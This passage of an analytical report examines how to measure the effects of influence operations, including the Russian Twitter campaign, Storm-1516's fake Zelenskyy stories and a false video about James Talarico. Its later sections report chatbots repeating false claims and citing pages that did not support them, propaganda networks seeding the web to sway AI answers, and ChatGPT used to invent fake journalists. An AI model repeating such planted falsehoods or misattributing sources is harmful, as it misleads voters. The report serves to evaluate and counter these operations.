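For nine people in ten, the Russian campaign amounted to little more than one post a month. In the last month before the election, when the agency was most active, users had an average of about 4 Russian posts a day in their feeds, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so the operation mostly reached people who were already likely to vote for Trump.

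Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more exposure had changed more than others in their views on eight policy issues, their general ideology, and how far apart they thought the two candidates were. The estimated relationships averaged 0.05 to 0.06 standard deviations, and for 17 of the 18 outcomes the researchers could rule out anything above 0.2. Their model of votes predicted that exposure had lowered Trump's support by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points lower to 0.78 higher.

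The top of that interval, 0.78 points, is close to Trump's winning margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 points. But the interval describes Twitter users, who were about a fifth of American adults. Across the whole electorate, 0.78 points becomes about 0.16. Each voter who switches directly from Clinton to Trump changes the gap between them by two votes, so even if everyone affected did this, the gap would change by about 0.33 points. This assumes that Twitter users voted at the same rate as everyone else and that Wisconsin was typical, but a decisive effect through Twitter looks unlikely.

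### What this design can't exclude

The main weakness is that exposure was not random. From the start, people with many Russian posts in their feeds followed different accounts and held different opinions from people with few. Comparing each person with their own earlier answers removes fixed differences between people, but the groups may already have been moving in different directions. For example, if strong Republicans had little room left to move towards Trump, their answers might not show an effect that other people's would have. Eady and colleagues say they can't confidently call their estimates causal.

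The limit of 0.2 standard deviations is also fairly loose. On a typical 0 to 100 scale it is about 5 points, close to the average effect of a single AI message in the large experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. The study is therefore good evidence against a dramatic change in attitudes but weaker evidence against an ordinary one.

Some effects would have been undetectable at any sample size. The first survey took place in April 2016, but the agency had been targeting Americans since at least 2015, so any opinions it had already changed were part of the baseline. A post in someone's feed is only a potential exposure, because the person may have scrolled past it or not logged in that day. The estimates also depend heavily on a few people with very high exposure. An operation that reached a different audience, such as undecided voters, could have a different effect.

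The study covers one platform, so it provides no evidence about Facebook or Instagram, or about the hacked Democratic emails, which had consequences that didn't depend on anyone believing a fake account. Eady and colleagues also warn that an operation may succeed through the reaction to its discovery.

A platform that discovers an operation could get better evidence by hiding the posts from a random half of the users who would otherwise see them, then surveying both halves before removing the accounts. But the platform would knowingly let the other half be deceived, which would be indefensible if the posts called for violence or gave a false polling date. It might be acceptable for a network with a few dozen readers, but that is too few people to measure an effect. This may be the main reason the best evidence on real operations is still observational.

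### Simulated campaigns

Simulation avoids the ethical problem by replacing the audience with software. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a social media platform with up to 100,000 agents, some of them ordinary users and others working for an influence campaign. Each simulated user has numerical values for attitudes such as trust in a source or support for a policy.

The researchers run the simulation with the campaign and again without it, keeping the rest of the setup matched. They call the difference directional lift:

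directional lift = average movement towards the campaign's goal with the campaign − average movement without it

The run without the campaign serves as the control group.

The comparison is sensible, and the simulation handles exposure more carefully than many tests on people do. A post can affect a user only if it appears in their feed and they encounter it. A model then assesses what the post says about the subject, and a rule that the researchers chose before the run determines whether the user's value changes and by how much. Doubling the change that each post can cause would produce a much larger lift without revealing anything new about people. Olejnik and colleagues state that directional lift "does not estimate real-world persuasion".

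A simulation can show what follows from a set of assumptions. A researcher can keep the persuasion rule fixed, change how the platform ranks posts, and see how much further the campaign's material spreads. A platform could use the same setup to test detection software, because the researchers know exactly which accounts belong to the campaign, while in a real operation nobody knows how many accounts they missed.

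Adding more agents to a simulation doesn't make its persuasion rule more realistic. If 100,000 simulated users all respond wrongly, the result will be very stable but still wrong, and language models have so far been poor at predicting which arguments change real people's minds. A fair test would be to set up a simulation without using the results of a field study, then see whether it predicts them. The eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive chatbot would be a good candidate, since it measured both how many people encountered the arguments and how far their opinions moved. A simulation that predicted exposure correctly but was badly wrong about opinion change would still be useful for studying exposure, but unsuitable for estimating how many votes an operation might change.

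## Effects that do not require changing anyone's mind

An influence operation can do harm without persuading anyone. Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026), in *State-sponsored agenda setting*, raise this objection to judging operations by their effect on attitudes and votes. Suppose Russia wants the US Congress to cut aid to Ukraine. It may not need to persuade any voters if it can get people talking about corruption in Kyiv, because politicians watch what their supporters discuss and may mistake the talk for a widely held opinion.

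Warren and colleagues also think that existing studies may miss some persuasion. Eady and colleagues compared Twitter users who had many Russian posts in their feeds with users who had few, but people also hear stories second-hand. If a story lowered support for aid by 3 points among everyone who heard it, and reached 80% of the first group and 60% of the second, support would fall by 2.4 points in the first group and 1.8 in the second, a gap of only 0.6 points. A small gap therefore doesn't prove a small effect. But this possibility isn't evidence that a story persuaded people, which researchers would still have to measure.

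### Changing what people talk about

Agenda setting is the effect of coverage on which subjects get people's attention and which aspects of those subjects they discuss. Warren and colleagues measured it for Storm-1516, a Russian-aligned campaign that spreads invented stories. The campaign places a story online, for example on a fake news site, and pays social media influencers to share it. Ordinary users then repeat it without knowing where it came from. In an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Linvill says the influencers take each story to communities that want to believe it.

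Between July 2023 and December 2024, the campaign released 11 stories in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife bought something extravagant, such as yachts, a French vineyard, a Bugatti or Cartier jewellery. The luxury brands made the stories easy to follow. Hardly anyone had mentioned Cartier and Zelenskyy together before, and it is difficult to discuss the jewellery story without the word. Warren and colleagues could therefore count posts on X:

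story's share = posts that mention Zelenskyy and the story's keywords ÷ all posts that mention Zelenskyy

For each story, they compared the share in the week of release and in each of the next four weeks with its average over the four weeks before release. They did the same with worldwide Google search scores. They also had a language model sort 40,000 posts about Zelenskyy into those that implied corruption, those that debunked such claims, and the rest.

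| | Posts with the story's keywords | Posts implying corruption | Searches with the story's keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average before release | Under 0.1% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Change in the week of release (points) | +7.6 | +6.8 | +5.3 |
| One week later | +0.9 | −0.6 | +2.5 |
| Two weeks later | +1.6 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| Four weeks later | +0.3 | +0.7 | +0.3 |

X had about 75,000 posts a day about Zelenskyy, so 7.6% of an average week is about 40,000 posts. Talk of corruption rose by nearly as much as talk of the stories, which suggests that the stories added to the accusations against Zelenskyy rather than replacing others.

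The effects were large but brief. In release weeks, the share of posts implying corruption rose by 6.8 percentage points, or about two thirds. The study covered 78 weeks, and the 11 release weeks raised the average share over that period by about 1 percentage point (11 × 6.8 ÷ 78), from roughly 10% to 11%. Warren and colleagues estimate that the campaign had a sustained influence over 7% to 10% of the discussion of its chosen topics, assuming that more than 50 stories they didn't measure had similar effects.

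The study has no control group, so it assumes that nothing else affected the discussion in the same weeks. That assumption is safe for a word like "Cartier" but less so for corruption in general, which also became a bigger topic several times without a new Storm-1516 story. The figures count posts rather than people, and presumably include posts by the paid influencers. Bots are a less likely explanation, because the results were similar or stronger when Warren and colleagues excluded the accounts with the fewest followers. They did not try to measure what AI contributed.

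Congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene linked to the yacht story while attacking aid to Ukraine, and JD Vance repeated another of the campaign's false stories, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026). Neither case shows that a story changed a politician's position. Greene, for example, may well have opposed the aid already.

To measure an agenda effect, an evaluator should track the share of posts, searches and news coverage about a story's subject before and after the story's release, ideally alongside a similar subject that the operation did not target. To study whether the discussion then affects policy, the evaluator could ask legislators' staff what they think the legislators' supporters want, before and after the story spreads, and compare the answers with polls. Believability matters less here than one might expect,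 because a ridiculous story can also dominate discussion for a week.

### Why a search is not a belief

The search findings show that people reacted outside X, but not that anyone believed the stories. Warren and colleagues suggest that people may turn to Google to check whether a story is true. Others may search because they find it funny, or because they are journalists. Nearly all the stories had been fact-checked, often quickly, so someone who looked up the Zelenskyy Bugatti story may have ended up more sceptical than before.

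The size of the effect is also uncertain. With only 11 stories, the 95% confidence interval for the rise in the week of release runs from about 0.6 to 10 points. Google's scores are relative, so they don't show how many people searched. In work on COVID-19 misinformation listed by the Social Science Research Council, Douglas-Durham and colleagues use the same kind of data to measure "public salience", or how prominent a claim is in people's minds, which is a fair description of what searches can show.

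To measure belief, a researcher could survey a random sample of people in the week the story spreads and ask whether Zelenskyy bought a Bugatti. The survey should also ask about a purchase the researcher has just made up, such as a helicopter, because some people will believe any such claim about a politician they dislike. If 12% believe he bought the Bugatti and 10% believe he bought the helicopter, the story has probably raised belief by about 2 percentage points.

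### The false video about James Talarico

Storm-1516 was also the likely source of a video released during the 2026 midterms. Jessica Brandt, former director of the US Foreign Malign Influence Center, describes the case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The video appeared on 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, and showed a supposed former student falsely accusing the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. It was probably AI-generated. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it.

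The next morning, the monitoring company NewsGuard asked several AI tools whether Talarico had faced accusations of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and AI Overview (the summary above its search results) and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention the matter. In September, Google and Microsoft had both announced safeguards for the midterms.

Brandt attributes the failure to a data void, a subject on which reliable information doesn't exist yet. *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student* (2026), in which the website Lead Stories debunked the video, is dated 21 October. In it, the real man whose name the video used said it wasn't him. Until such articles appear, a search tool may find little except the accusation.

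The size of the video's audience in Texas is unknown, since many viewers may have lived elsewhere. A week later copies were still online, some with hundreds of shares, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). Nobody has published figures on how many people asked a chatbot about the claim, or whether the video or the chatbots' answers changed any votes. Talarico won, according to Cobler's *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (2026), but the result doesn't show that the video had no effect, because he might have won by more without it.

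Brandt argues that chatbots lent the claim authority by presenting it as an answer, and helped it reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. The point about authority is plausible, but the one about audience needs evidence. Most people who ask whether a candidate has been accused of abuse have probably already heard a rumour, so the chatbots may have done more to confirm the story for them than to spread it to new people.

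### How often chatbots repeat falsehoods

Some operations may be trying to influence chatbots directly by filling the web with false claims for them to find. The best-known example is the Moscow-based Pravda network, which had about 182 websites according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). UTS also quotes John Dougan, an American who makes propaganda in Moscow, boasting that his websites had "infected" about 35% of the world's AI.

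The measured rate at which chatbots repeat propaganda varies widely with the questions asked. In March 2025, NewsGuard found that ten chatbots repeated the Pravda network's arguments a third of the time (Axios, 2025, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*). In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot spotted the false premise (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). Overall, the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, although AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*).

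Two months later, the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) published a much more worrying result in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. But GDI had deliberately chosen topics with little or no mainstream coverage. The monastery was in the news, so the chatbots could find accurate reports about it. Neither test measures how often an ordinary user gets a false answer.

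To find that out, an evaluator should use questions that people actually ask and repeat them every few hours after a new falsehood appears, since the Talarico errors came in the first day. The evaluator also needs the number of users who asked, which only the companies have. Even then, a false answer harms a voter's judgement only if the voter believes it, so this effect often depends on persuasion. An evaluator can test that by showing the false answer to a random half of participants and an accurate one to the rest.

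Believability matters more here than in ordinary persuasion because an editor or a chatbot decides whether the public sees the story. The Iranian operation that OpenAI disrupted had to get its articles past editors. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the operators used ChatGPT to create seven imaginary journalists and write their copy. An editor who learns that a reporter doesn't exist will probably drop the article, even if readers would have accepted its argument. Whether a chatbot passes on a story depends on whether it treats the page as a reliable source, which readers' credibility ratings can't show. A developer could test this by adding the page to a private copy of the search results and checking whether the chatbot cites it.

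### Crowding out and harassing other speakers

An operation can also make it harder for other people to be heard. In *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, from Georgetown's McCourt School, Renée DiResta says that fake likes and shares make a position look more popular than it is and sometimes crowd out genuine discussion. Such crowding out is plausible, especially where space is limited. If a website shows the 20 most popular comments and fake accounts push ten of their own onto the list, ten genuine comments drop off it, even if no one agrees with the fake ones.

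Harassment can silence people more directly. A NewsGuard account in the AI Incident Database describes a YouTube video that threatened the company's co-chief executive and his family. It included an aerial shot of his home and calls to his unlisted phone number, and NewsGuard traced it to Dougan. An operation can also harm the people whose names it uses. Another false video in the midterms attributed invented claims to Haya Akbik, a former intern for the Ohio Senate candidate Sherrod Brown. Akbik told the Associated Press, in the story carried by MPR News, that the video harmed her reputation and the senator. Neither harassment nor damage to a person's reputation depends on a voter changing their mind, although reputational damage does require someone to take the accusation seriously.

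These cases show that such harm happens, but not how much discussion it suppresses. An evaluator should count how many genuine users post about the subject before and during a flood of fake accounts, and measure how much of what readers see comes from those genuine users. For harassment, an evaluator might count how many journalists or candidates stop speaking or withdraw. Fake comments need to be believable enough to get past moderators, and they need to be more believable if an official is counting them as the views of constituents. Even a badly written threat works if its target thinks the sender might carry it out.

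### Losing trust in genuine material

Fakes may also make people doubt things that are real. A politician caught on a genuine recording can call it AI-generated, and the excuse is more convincing if voters have recently seen good fakes. Zelly Martin, a communication researcher at the University of Tampa, told PolitiFact in June 2026 that voters will have "a harder and harder time telling truth from fiction", and that candidates will have to spend more time answering false stories. These are predictions, and each would need to be measured separately.

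A test of lost trust, like any truth test, has to include genuine items. For example, a control group might accept 80% of genuine videos and 40% of fake ones, while a group that has just learned about several convincing fakes accepts 65% and 25%. The gap between genuine and fake is 40 points in both groups, but the second group rejects 35% of the genuine videos instead of 20%. Researchers should measure that increase and repeat the test some weeks later, because the suspicion may fade like other effects.

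This effect does change people's minds about what they can trust, though not about the claim in the fake. Believability also works differently here than in persuasion, because the damage comes when people learn that something they would have believed was false. A fake that nobody exposes gives them no reason to doubt real videos. Chatbots may not help them tell what is real, since Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a policy institute, found that most of the chatbots they tested couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own.

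### Calling it manipulation

As the objection says, an operation can succeed, or do serious harm, without changing opinions on its subject. The fact that nobody has found a shift in votes therefore doesn't clear Storm-1516. But an evaluator would also be wrong to drop the persuasion test and say that the operation "manipulated the public anyway". A rise in posts about Cartier shows that people talked about a story. Readers will take "manipulated the public" to mean that the story deceived people or bypassed their judgement, which the study didn't measure.

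The makers of the Talarico video clearly tried to deceive people. The chatbots that repeated it made an error, which their developers can fix without knowing how many voters it misled. Threatening a journalist's family is closer to coercion than to manipulation. Showing that any of these also changed public opinion requires a comparison with people or places it didn't reach.

Exaggerating the impact of foreign campaigns can itself do harm. Warren and colleagues acknowledge that it can embolden the people who run the campaigns. They also quote a warning that fixating on foreign disinformation may encourage a "conspiratorial outlook", in which people who disagree are seen as merely repeating what foreign spies tell them.
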